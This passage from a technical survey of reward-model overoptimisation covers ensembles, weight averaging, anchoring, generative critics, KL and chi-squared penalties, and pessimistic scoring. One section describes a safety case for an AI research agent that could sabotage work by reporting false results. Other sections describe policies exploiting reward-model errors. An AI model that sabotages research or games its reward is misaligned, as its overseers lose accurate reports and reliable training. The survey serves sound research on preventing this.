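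| With the pairs of Liu and colleagues | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| With the pairs of Srivastava and colleagues | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

The first column of results hardly changes, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have seen no reason to add the extra pairs. But Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new answers, so the reward model learned from a stronger model's standard for good answers as well as from the new labels. When a weaker open model did the rewriting, another version of the reward model, which reads both answers together, scored 67.9% on reWordBench, down from 72.7% with Gemini but still well above the 60.0% it scored without new pairs.

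Crome also chose better answers in best-of-n, according to GPT-4. With 4 draws, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%. With 32 draws, the figures were 45% and 22%. The lead grows in percentage points only because there are fewer ties, and the ratio stays at about two to one.

A test on harmful requests is less reassuring. As the number of draws increased from 2 to 32, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 33% to 42% under the ordinary reward model and from 32% to 39% under Crome. Selecting from more draws still made the results worse under Crome, though more slowly than under the ordinary model.

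The rewriting takes several calls to a language model for every original pair, which Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge could be expensive for very large datasets. *HARVE* (2026) needs far fewer pairs because it uses a small set of matched good and exploitative answers to edit a finished reward model without retraining it. It also provides a test of 1,203 such pairs covering 13 patterns of exploitation. Eight reward models took the test, and they failed badly in particular categories.

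### Reweighting the labels already collected

New labels may be unnecessary if the old ones can be made to count differently. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pause training, reweight the original comparisons towards answers that the current policy is likely to write, retrain the reward model and continue. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ gets the weight

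$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w)\,\pi_i(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_w)\,\pi_1(y_l)}$$

This is a density ratio that the developer can calculate instead of estimating, because a language model gives the probability of any answer.

The experiments used a known judge and about 278,000 correctly labelled pairs of summaries. With ordinary training, the judge preferred the summaries of a 1-billion-parameter policy to reference summaries 62.9% of the time. With three stages of reweighting, this rose to 73.6%. The gain on chatbot instructions was only about three points.

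It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights. To stop a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raise each weight to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only 1.4% more than a pair whose probability hasn't changed. At each stage, they also began measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a set of single runs, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and changing the KL penalty alone reached 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model brought the result to 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Repeated runs of the main experiment typically differed by two or three points, so the gains from reweighting could be partly noise.

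The method requires no new labels, only the computation to retrain the reward model. But as the policy gets better at finding new kinds of answer, there are fewer relevant pairs to weight.

### The low-stakes argument

If developers keep collecting labels while a system is in use, perhaps a scoring model doesn't need to generalise well at all. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made an argument of this kind in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period is important. The argument has four premises:

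- When people examine a decision, they can label it correctly.
- They keep labelling a random sample of the decisions that the system is currently making.
- Retraining on these labels corrects the errors they reveal.
- The errors made before the correction are cheap enough to tolerate.

An example with invented figures shows how the premises work together. A system makes a million decisions a day, and a change in its inputs makes 2% of them wrong. The developer needs a week to notice, collect labels and retrain. If each error costs a dollar, the total loss is

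$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 7 \times \$1 = \$140{,}000$$

Another change in the inputs will cause another loss, but only until retraining is done, so the damage doesn't build up even if the scoring model generalises badly every time. The accuracy of the labels then becomes a bigger problem than distribution shift.

Retraining may not fully correct errors. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, fresh, correct labels greatly reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, and policies that had already gone wrong often failed to recover. A developer may therefore have to restart from an earlier version of the system, which takes longer than a routine update.

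The main objection is that a rare error can be irreversible. Suppose one decision in ten million causes a disaster. At a million decisions a day, that is one disaster every ten days. If annotators check a random thousand decisions a day, they will find one about every 27 years, after roughly a thousand disasters. Labelling every decision would find the first one immediately, but that is still too late if nobody can undo it.

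Christiano's argument is compatible with this, because it sets high-stakes errors aside as a separate problem so that researchers can concentrate on getting the labels right. Deliberately searching for failures is one way to approach that problem, since an attacker can produce a dangerous case in testing before it occurs in use. For this purpose, the search would have to find nearly every serious failure, which is a much stronger requirement than slowing overoptimisation.

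### A safety case that needs training to continue

The same reasoning supports a more detailed proposal from the UK AI Security Institute. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system in this case is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results.

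The company trains the agent through debate, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answer and a judge who could not have assessed the answer alone decides which system is right. The safety case depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest during deployment, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

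Debate is meant to make labels accurate on questions that are too hard for people to judge alone, but it does not solve the problem of coverage. Research keeps moving to new questions, and an agent that was honest on the training questions might not be honest on those. Buhl and colleagues therefore have the company keep training the agent on its current work throughout deployment. If the company stopped training but kept using the agent, it would lose its main reason to believe the agent stays honest, even if the agent had been perfectly honest when training stopped.

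The setting has to tolerate errors because the agent will make some before continued training corrects them. Research often meets this condition, because colleagues can repeat an experiment that gave a false result. The condition is harder to meet when the company acts on a result straight away, for example by releasing a new system that the agent has wrongly reported to be safe. Buhl and colleagues present their argument as a sketch and list open problems that researchers would have to solve first. One is guaranteeing that the agent explores enough during training, because debate can't correct a strategy that the agent doesn't try until after deployment.

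## Changing the scoring model

Continued labelling is expensive, and the labels arrive only after the scoring model has started making mistakes. Researchers have therefore also tried changing the scoring model while keeping the same labels. Many different rules can fit those labels, and changing the model can influence which one it learns or make its scores more conservative where the rules disagree. However, it adds no information about which answers people prefer.

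### Asking several scorers at once

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same labels but with different random seeds. As in active querying, their scores can differ where the labels don't determine the right score, so a wide spread suggests that an answer is unlike the training data.

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

- the mean, $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$
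- the minimum, $\min_i r_i$
- the mean minus a penalty on the variance, $\bar r - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$

The table applies them to three answers with invented scores. It uses $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best in their best-of-n experiments.

| Answer | True score | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
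| Short and correct | 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Gibberish that fools scorer 1 | −1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.2 | −0.53 |
| Empty list that fools all three | −1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The mean ranks the gibberish above the correct answer because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The other two rules rank the correct answer above the gibberish. But the empty list ranks above both under every rule, because the scorers give it similar scores.

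Taking the minimum also requires the scorers to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't ensure. If scorer 3 scored every answer 100 points higher, its score would never be the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small training term that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five proxies against a known judge, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws. Compared with the average single proxy, ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 30% when the labels were correct and about 75% when a quarter were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the proxies' scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A penalty weight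 of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the true score, while a single proxy needed a weight 20 times as large.

### Errors that all the scorers share

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google were less optimistic. They used human preference data to study how different the members of an ensemble are. They pretrained five copies of T5, an early Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

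These reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, but they also tended to score each other's top choices too high.

An ensemble should therefore work better if its members come from different pretraining runs, and it did. On summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting policy's own in 85.3% of cases when a single scorer made the selection, 87.3% when five scorers from one pretraining run did, and 90% when the five came from different runs. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's score fell most often with single scorers, and with ensembles from different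 runs it fell only at the smallest size.

Policies trained with these ensembles still developed some unwanted behaviors. In the assistant training data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists, whether the reward came from the full ensemble or from one of three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

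Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates rise near the border between good and bad answers but are too low far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Active querying also misses uncertainty far from the training data.

The known-judge design may hide this problem, because rewarding lists counts as correct if the judge favours them as the proxies do. Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their larger reward model, trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, detected less overoptimisation than PaLM 2, a general-purpose model prompted to compare answers.

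A little algebra shows what averaging can and can't remove. Suppose that scorer $i$ gives an answer

$$r_i = r^* + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $r^*$ is the true score, $b$ is an error that all the scorers share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent error with mean zero. Averaging five scorers reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to 45% of its original size, and a hundred scorers reduce it to 10%. The shared error $b$ stays the same.

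Optimisation then amplifies the remaining errors. If training maximises the score $r$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. Overrating an answer by 1 point therefore multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored answer by 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1, and by 148 when $\lambda$ is 0.2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the errors are unbiased, training on a growing ensemble of scorers approaches the result of training on the true score. If the scorers share errors, adding more scorers does not remove the damage from those errors.

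Running five reward models also takes five times as much compute as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by putting three output layers on a single 1.3-billion-parameter network. Under reinforcement learning, this reached about the same true score as three separate reward models. The three output layers share nearly all of the network, so perhaps the separate models did not differ much from each other either.

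### Averaging the weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores, which produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. This works, even though a neural network's output is not a simple sum of its parameters, because all the models start from the same pretrained network and stay close to it. Averaging two such models usually gives a model at least as accurate as the two are on average.

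Averaging the models' parameters can also suppress mistakes that averaging their scores would keep. Suppose a feature affects the score through two parameters multiplied together, one that detects the feature and one that rewards it. All ten models have learned a useful feature, and both of its parameters are 1 in every model. One model has also memorised a quirk of a mislabelled pair. Both parameters for that quirk are 1 in that model and 0 in the other nine. The table shows how much each feature contributes after averaging.

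| | Averaging scores | Averaging parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Feature that all ten models learned | 1 | 1 |
| Quirk that one model memorised | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

This helps with label noise because each training run sees the data in a different order and with slightly different settings, so the runs memorise wrong labels in different ways. Ramé and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles, by contrast, did memorise the wrong labels. But a shortcut that all ten models have learned remains at full strength, as the useful feature does.

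In summarisation experiments, a policy trained on an averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as measured by a proxy for human preference. A separate control score still rose and then fell during reinforcement learning. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the score's peak and delayed its fall.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the most helpful variety comes from using separate pretraining runs, but weight averaging can't use it. Networks from separate runs store what they have learned in incompatible ways, so averaging their parameters would produce a model that doesn't work. Ramé and colleagues instead start their reward models from different points in the fine-tuning of one pretrained model, which gives some variety while keeping the parameters compatible enough to average.

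### Holding on to pretrained features

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can damage general features that the language model acquired in pretraining. Le and colleagues try to prevent this by anchoring the reward model to a frozen copy of the original. For each preference pair, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,(D_A + D_B), \qquad D = \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - h_t^{0}\rVert^2$$

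Here $h_t$ is the reward model's final-layer representation at token $t$ of an answer, and $h_t^0$ is the frozen copy's representation at the same token. $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $d$ is the number of values in each representation. The penalty is the average squared change per value, summed over answers A and B. It adds about 14% to training time and nothing afterwards, because the developer can discard the frozen copy once training ends.

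They compared anchoring with ordinary training and two other methods on the weak labels and unseen datasets described earlier. Anchoring came first or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons. That figure somewhat overstates its advantage, because 48 of the 60 comparisons come from counting 24 tests on unseen datasets twice. The second count subtracts any accuracy that a model lost on its own dataset relative to its small teacher. The anchored models never lost any, so the subtraction could only lower the other methods' scores.

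The averages are more informative. On unseen datasets, ordinary training on weak labels left a model 6.37 points behind one trained on the new dataset's gold labels. Anchoring reduced this gap to 5.45, and training on the original dataset's gold labels instead reduced it to 5.22. Anchoring helped almost as much as replacing the weak labels, but most of the gap remained either way. Le and colleagues didn't anchor the models they trained on gold labels, so it is unclear whether combining the two would reduce the gap further.

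Results for single datasets were erratic. When Llama was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness test, anchoring increased its lead over its teacher from 1.46 points to 8.19, the largest improvement over ordinary training in the study. When Qwen was trained and tested on the same data, anchoring took it from roughly matching its teacher to 2.61 points below, the largest decline. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to did not fix this. Whether the pretrained features are worth preserving evidently depends on the model as well as the data.

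Simpler restraints gave part of the benefit. In the same Llama setting, stopping training early gave a lead of 3.80 points on Anthropic's test, and penalising changes in the parameters gave 4.16. On UltraFeedback, the parameter penalty gave 9.03 points, compared with 7.93 for anchoring. Anchoring worked best at the weakest of the three strengths that Le and colleagues tried, so an even weaker one might have done better.

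In 2024, Yang and colleagues had already proposed protecting a reward model's internal representations by regularising them. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method. It keeps the layer that predicts the next word and continues to train it on text from a stronger language model, the teacher, while the same network learns to score answers. A network that can still write well should have kept most of its knowledge of language.

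### Scorers that reason before they judge

An ordinary reward model scores an answer in one pass through the network, so it spends the same computation on each token however hard the answer is to judge. A generative scorer writes out reasoning first, which lets it use more computation before giving a score.

The best evidence that this helps with unfamiliar inputs comes from *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a critic, which reads part of a maths solution and predicts how likely a particular language model is to finish it correctly. The language model's training uses these predictions to work out which steps deserve credit. The paper's generative critic reasons in writing and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which is converted to a probability $p$. The critic earns a reward of $1 - (o - p)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the solution turned out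 to be correct and 0 if it didn't. For example, predicting 0.8 for a solution that fails earns 0.36.

They trained both kinds of critic on one set of maths problems and compared their mean squared errors on four sets.

| Test problems | Shift | One-pass critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500, easier maths | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39.3% |
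| AIME 2024, harder maths | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, science questions | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage generally grew as the problems became less familiar, with a small dip at the end. But the one-pass critic was more accurate on AIME and GPQA than on familiar problems, so these sets must also differ in how predictable the outcomes are, which may explain some of the growing advantage.

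Reasoning was not enough by itself. GPT-5, which received instructions but no training on outcomes, had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained critic with 8 billion parameters. Shan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had too little information about the abilities of the model whose success it had to predict.

In full training runs, policies trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for a one-pass critic, but used about 2.1 times the computation per step. These results provide little evidence about resistance to exploitation. The reward came from checking final answers, so fooling the critic would not have increased it, and the critic kept learning from new outcomes throughout training.

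The evidence is more mixed for scorers that judge preferences. Zhou and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, a test whose hard section pairs a plain correct answer with a wrong one in a more elaborate style. Four large prompted judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 74% to 84% on the easy section, where style favours the correct answer, but only 46% to 54% on the hard section. Irrelevant differences in length and formatting were enough to lower their accuracy to roughly chance.

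Ordinary reward models with 3 billion parameters scored 14% and 20% on the hard section when they learned from AI labels on newly generated answers. The same network scored 43% when it learned from the original dataset's answers and high-quality labels. Zhou and colleagues changed both the answers and the labels, so either could have caused the improvement, but it is larger than any they got by changing how they trained the reward model.

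Writing a critique before scoring can even make a small scorer less accurate. With GPT-4o as teacher, a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote its own critique first reached 64.2% on RewardBench, compared with 70.3% for an ordinary reward model. A similar model that read GPT-4o's critiques instead reached 75.4%. Apparently the reasoning has to be good to be useful, and a small model's often isn't. Raychev and colleagues also found, using story-writing proxies that reasoned, that better judgement doesn't guarantee better training.

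### Passing a judge's knowledge to a cheaper scorer

RM-Distiller tries to get the benefit of a strong judge without running it every time. It uses the judge as a teacher for an ordinary reward model, which scores an answer in one pass. The reward model learns more from the teacher than which answer is better. Much as in Crome, the teacher rewrites each rejected answer, changing as little as possible to make it good. In one example, the wrong answer gives `L[0]` as the last element of a Python list, and the rewrite changes only the 0 to −1. The teacher also scores both answers, and the reward model learns to match the gap between the scores. Finally, the reward model gets the continued training in word prediction described above.

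On EvalBiasBench, a set of pairs designed to expose shortcuts, the new reward models raised accuracy from 30.0% to 57.5% with GPT-4o as teacher and from 47.5% to 63.8% with Qwen3-14B. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary reward model trained by GPT-4o usually preferred the wrong answer, and the new models were only modestly better than chance. On IFBench, which tests whether answers follow detailed instructions, the new reward models scored about 58%, higher than either teacher.

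Most of this method changes the data rather than the scoring model, since rewriting answers creates new inputs and scoring them creates richer labels. Zhou and colleagues added its parts one at a time and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training method | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Adding score gaps | 72.7% | 75.7% |
| Adding rewritten answers | 76.8% | 78.7% |
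| Adding word prediction | 79.5% | 80.2% |

Word prediction, the only part that doesn't change the preference data, accounts for 2.7 of the 9.2 points gained with GPT-4o and 1.5 of the 8.4 gained with Qwen. The order of the parts may affect these figures, because a part that comes last has less left to improve.

Policies trained on the new reward models also scored higher on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions. The gain in length-adjusted win rate was about two to three points with three reinforcement learning algorithms. GPT-4o was the teacher and also judged this test, so some of the gain may reflect its biases.

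### Treating new objects as familiar ones

Another option is to change the reward model's inputs rather than the model itself. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) does this for robots that learn from demonstrations. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot later finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber on the table. The learned reward covers only paintbrushes, so its scores for the new objects are arbitrary.

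GIFT first gives a language model the person's demonstrations alongside less suitable behaviour in the same scenes, and asks what the person was trying to do. The answer might be "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the language model decides which of them serve that purpose. The system then describes the clay to the reward model as a paintbrush and the toothbrush as an irrelevant object. If $R$ is the learned reward, $\xi$ is a new attempt and $f$ is this translation, the new score is simply

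$$\tilde R(\xi) = R(f(\xi))$$

The demonstrations fit many rules, including "pack paintbrushes" and "pack long thin things", and the language model uses common sense to pick one. Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with a robot arm and over 50 objects, with new objects in each test. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their names, or by asking the language model without first inferring a purpose. For each method, they measured how often the reward gave the highest score to the attempt a person would prefer. GIFT did 20% better than the next best method on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% better on moving a mug and sweeping up a spill.

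The method depends on inferring the right purpose at the right level of generality. If the language model infers "set aside painting supplies", clay becomes irrelevant. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT can't yet abstain when its answer is uncertain. It also translates only what the objects are, leaving positions and movements unchanged, so it would not have corrected the reward models that encouraged spinning a robot arm or moving a spoon behind someone's head.

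### What the base model has to get right

Each method relies on something the underlying language model already does well, rather than on new labels. The table lists that ability alongside the strongest optimisation researchers applied.

| Method | What it assumes | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Members make different mistakes | Best-of-12,500 and long reinforcement learning |
| Weight averaging | Runs from one pretrained model share good features but not errors | Reinforcement learning until the control score fell |
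| Anchoring | Pretrained features suit the new data too | Best-of-4 |
| Generative critic | The model can reason about the problem | Reinforcement learning, but with rewards from checked answers |
| RM-Distiller | The teacher judges and rewrites well | Reinforcement learning with three algorithms |
| GIFT | The language model can infer what a person wants | Ranking sets of robot movements |

Only ensembles and weight averaging were tested under optimisation strong enough for the true score, or a substitute for it, to rise and then fall. Both delayed or reduced the fall, but neither reliably prevented it. Le and colleagues found that anchoring made the best-of-4 choice right about two percentage points more often, but they left reinforcement learning to future work. Policies trained with RM-Distiller improved, but Zhou and colleagues compared finished policies, so their results don't show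 how much longer training could continue before quality fell.

Some of the assumptions also conflict. Anchoring and weight averaging both rely on a single pretrained model, so if that model represents length more clearly than correctness, they may preserve the shortcut that a developer wants to remove. Ensembles from separate pretraining runs partly protect against the quirks of any one run. But all five of Eisenstein and colleagues' runs used the same collection of web text, and the ensemble still learned to reward lists.

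## Limiting how hard a score is optimised

No change to the scoring model removes all its errors, and developers rarely know where the remaining ones are. Developers can also limit how much the scores influence the policy. These methods add no training labels, but nearly all have a setting that controls how strict the limit is, and choosing it well takes some knowledge of the true score.

### The KL penalty on three answers

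The most common limit is the KL penalty, which most RLHF implementations still used in 2026, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the proxy score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers often charge the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end of the answer. If the starting policy gave a token a 10% chance and the trained policy gives it 40%, that token costs $\lambda \ln 4$, or about $1.4\lambda$.

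The ideal policy is the one described earlier for ensembles, and its formula is called exponential tilting:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\lambda \ln Z - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

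Suppose the policy can give three answers. An ordinary one has a true score of 0, a good one 1 and a bad one −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the bad one a 3.

| $\lambda$ | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | KL divergence | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 70.5% | 29.1% | 0.4% | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
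| 1 | 58.6% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 29.8% | 55.1% | 15.1% | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 6.28 | 2.86 | −0.87 |

The true score peaks at about 0.45, when $\lambda$ is near 0.6. The proxy score keeps rising past that point, so a developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell where the peak is. The penalty also can't distinguish the good answer from the overrated one, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

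### A small divergence can hide a huge score

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, so making a very rare answer far more common can add little KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely for this reason. Their result applies when the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. In that case, for any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy beats the target within the budget.

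To construct such a policy, they choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of answers scoring above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. The relative probabilities of those answers stay the same, and all other answers become slightly less likely. The boosted answers add at least $c/t \times t = c$ to the average score. If their original probability was $p(t)$, the KL divergence is roughly

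$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{p(t)}$$

The table uses $c = 10$ and compares a heavy tail with a light one.

| Threshold $t$ | New share of answers above $t$ | KL if $p(t) = 1/t^3$ | KL if $p(t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average proxy score rises by at least 10 in every row. The KL divergence needed for this rise stays at about 10 with the light tail but falls towards zero with the heavy tail. In the last row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 are what the starting policy would have written, so if the extreme scores are errors, users get no benefit. A larger $\lambda$ doesn't help with the heavy tail, because the KL divergence can be made small enough to keep the penalty below the gain in score.

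The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two public reward models. For one of them, the scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They then searched for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. Their search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so more extreme scores could exist.

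If the tails are light, they can't explain why the true score falls in experiments. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true score, and true scores are unbounded above, weakening the penalty raises the true score without limit. They therefore suspect that real errors depend on the true score. In one of their examples, true scores follow a bell curve and the reward model misjudges only middling answers. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the most extreme proxy scores still come almost entirely from middling answers, so strong selection chooses those.

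### Penalising the ratio itself

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

This penalty uses the probability ratio directly, whereas KL uses its logarithm. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the last table, the penalty is about 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, so it grows as the KL divergence approaches zero.

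It also leads to a guarantee about the true score. Rescale the true score $T$ and the proxy score $P$ so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation there. Then $P = \rho T + e$, where the error $e$ has mean 0 and variance $1 - \rho^2$. Under a new policy, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right) e\right] \le \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

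by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[T] \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[P] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

A developer can estimate $\rho$ from accurate labels on the starting policy's answers, and can measure the other terms on the right-hand side without true scores. Limiting KL divergence gives no such bound. In the heavy-tailed example, the scores have an ordinary, finite standard deviation, but the average error can still rise by 10 with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy.

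For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$. If proxy scores follow a bell curve and $\rho$ is 0.9, the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.59 standard deviations with 4 draws and 0.66 with 16, but does not guarantee any gain with 64. The real gain may be larger, since the bound assumes the worst possible errors.

In the three-answer example, a chi-squared penalty does far better than KL. With the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\chi^2$, the ideal policy is

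$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - \nu}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier now grows in a straight line with the score, not exponentially. At $\lambda = 0.203$, $\nu$ is 0, so the overrated answer's multiplier is only three times the good answer's. The good answer gets 98.5% of the probability and the overrated one 1.5%, for an average true score of 0.97. The example suits this penalty because the overrated answer starts out so rare, and a much weaker chi-squared penalty would still end in disaster.

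The difference was smaller in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model's scores as the true scores. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a gap smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true scores to pick the best strength for each penalty.

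The choice of what to penalise mattered more for agents that act over many steps. A simulated insulin controller can give slightly too little insulin each time, which barely changes its choices but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the controller's choices did no better than the starting policy. Penalising changes in the situations it reached, together with its choices in them, achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true score. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

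### Optimising a lower estimate

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm and the minimum rule for ensembles are both pessimistic, lowering scores most where they are least certain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic score that suits the KL-penalised objective. For an ensemble with scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, it is

$$\tilde r = -\lambda \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\lambda}\right)$$

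This approaches the mean of the scores when the KL penalty is very strong and the minimum when it is very weak. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\lambda$. The three rules that Coste and colleagues compared are therefore all approximations to one formula, which becomes more pessimistic as the policy is allowed to move more freely. In the earlier ensemble example, at $\lambda = 1$, the gibberish that one of the three scorers overrated gets 0.34 and the correct answer gets 0.99. The empty list that all three overrated still gets the highest score.

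Pessimism can make the KL penalty unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic. Policies trained against this model did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas removing the penalty with the ordinary reward model led to exploitation.

Huang and colleagues apply pessimism to selection. In best-of-n, a larger n makes it more likely that the draws include an excellent answer, but also that they include one with a large scoring error. If $C$ is the coverage coefficient and $\varepsilon$ the reward model's error, and scores run from 0 to 1, the shortfall from the better policy is at most about

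$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.54 at 20 draws, 0.19 at 160 and 1.0 at 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, can bring the shortfall down to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, or 0.03 in this case.

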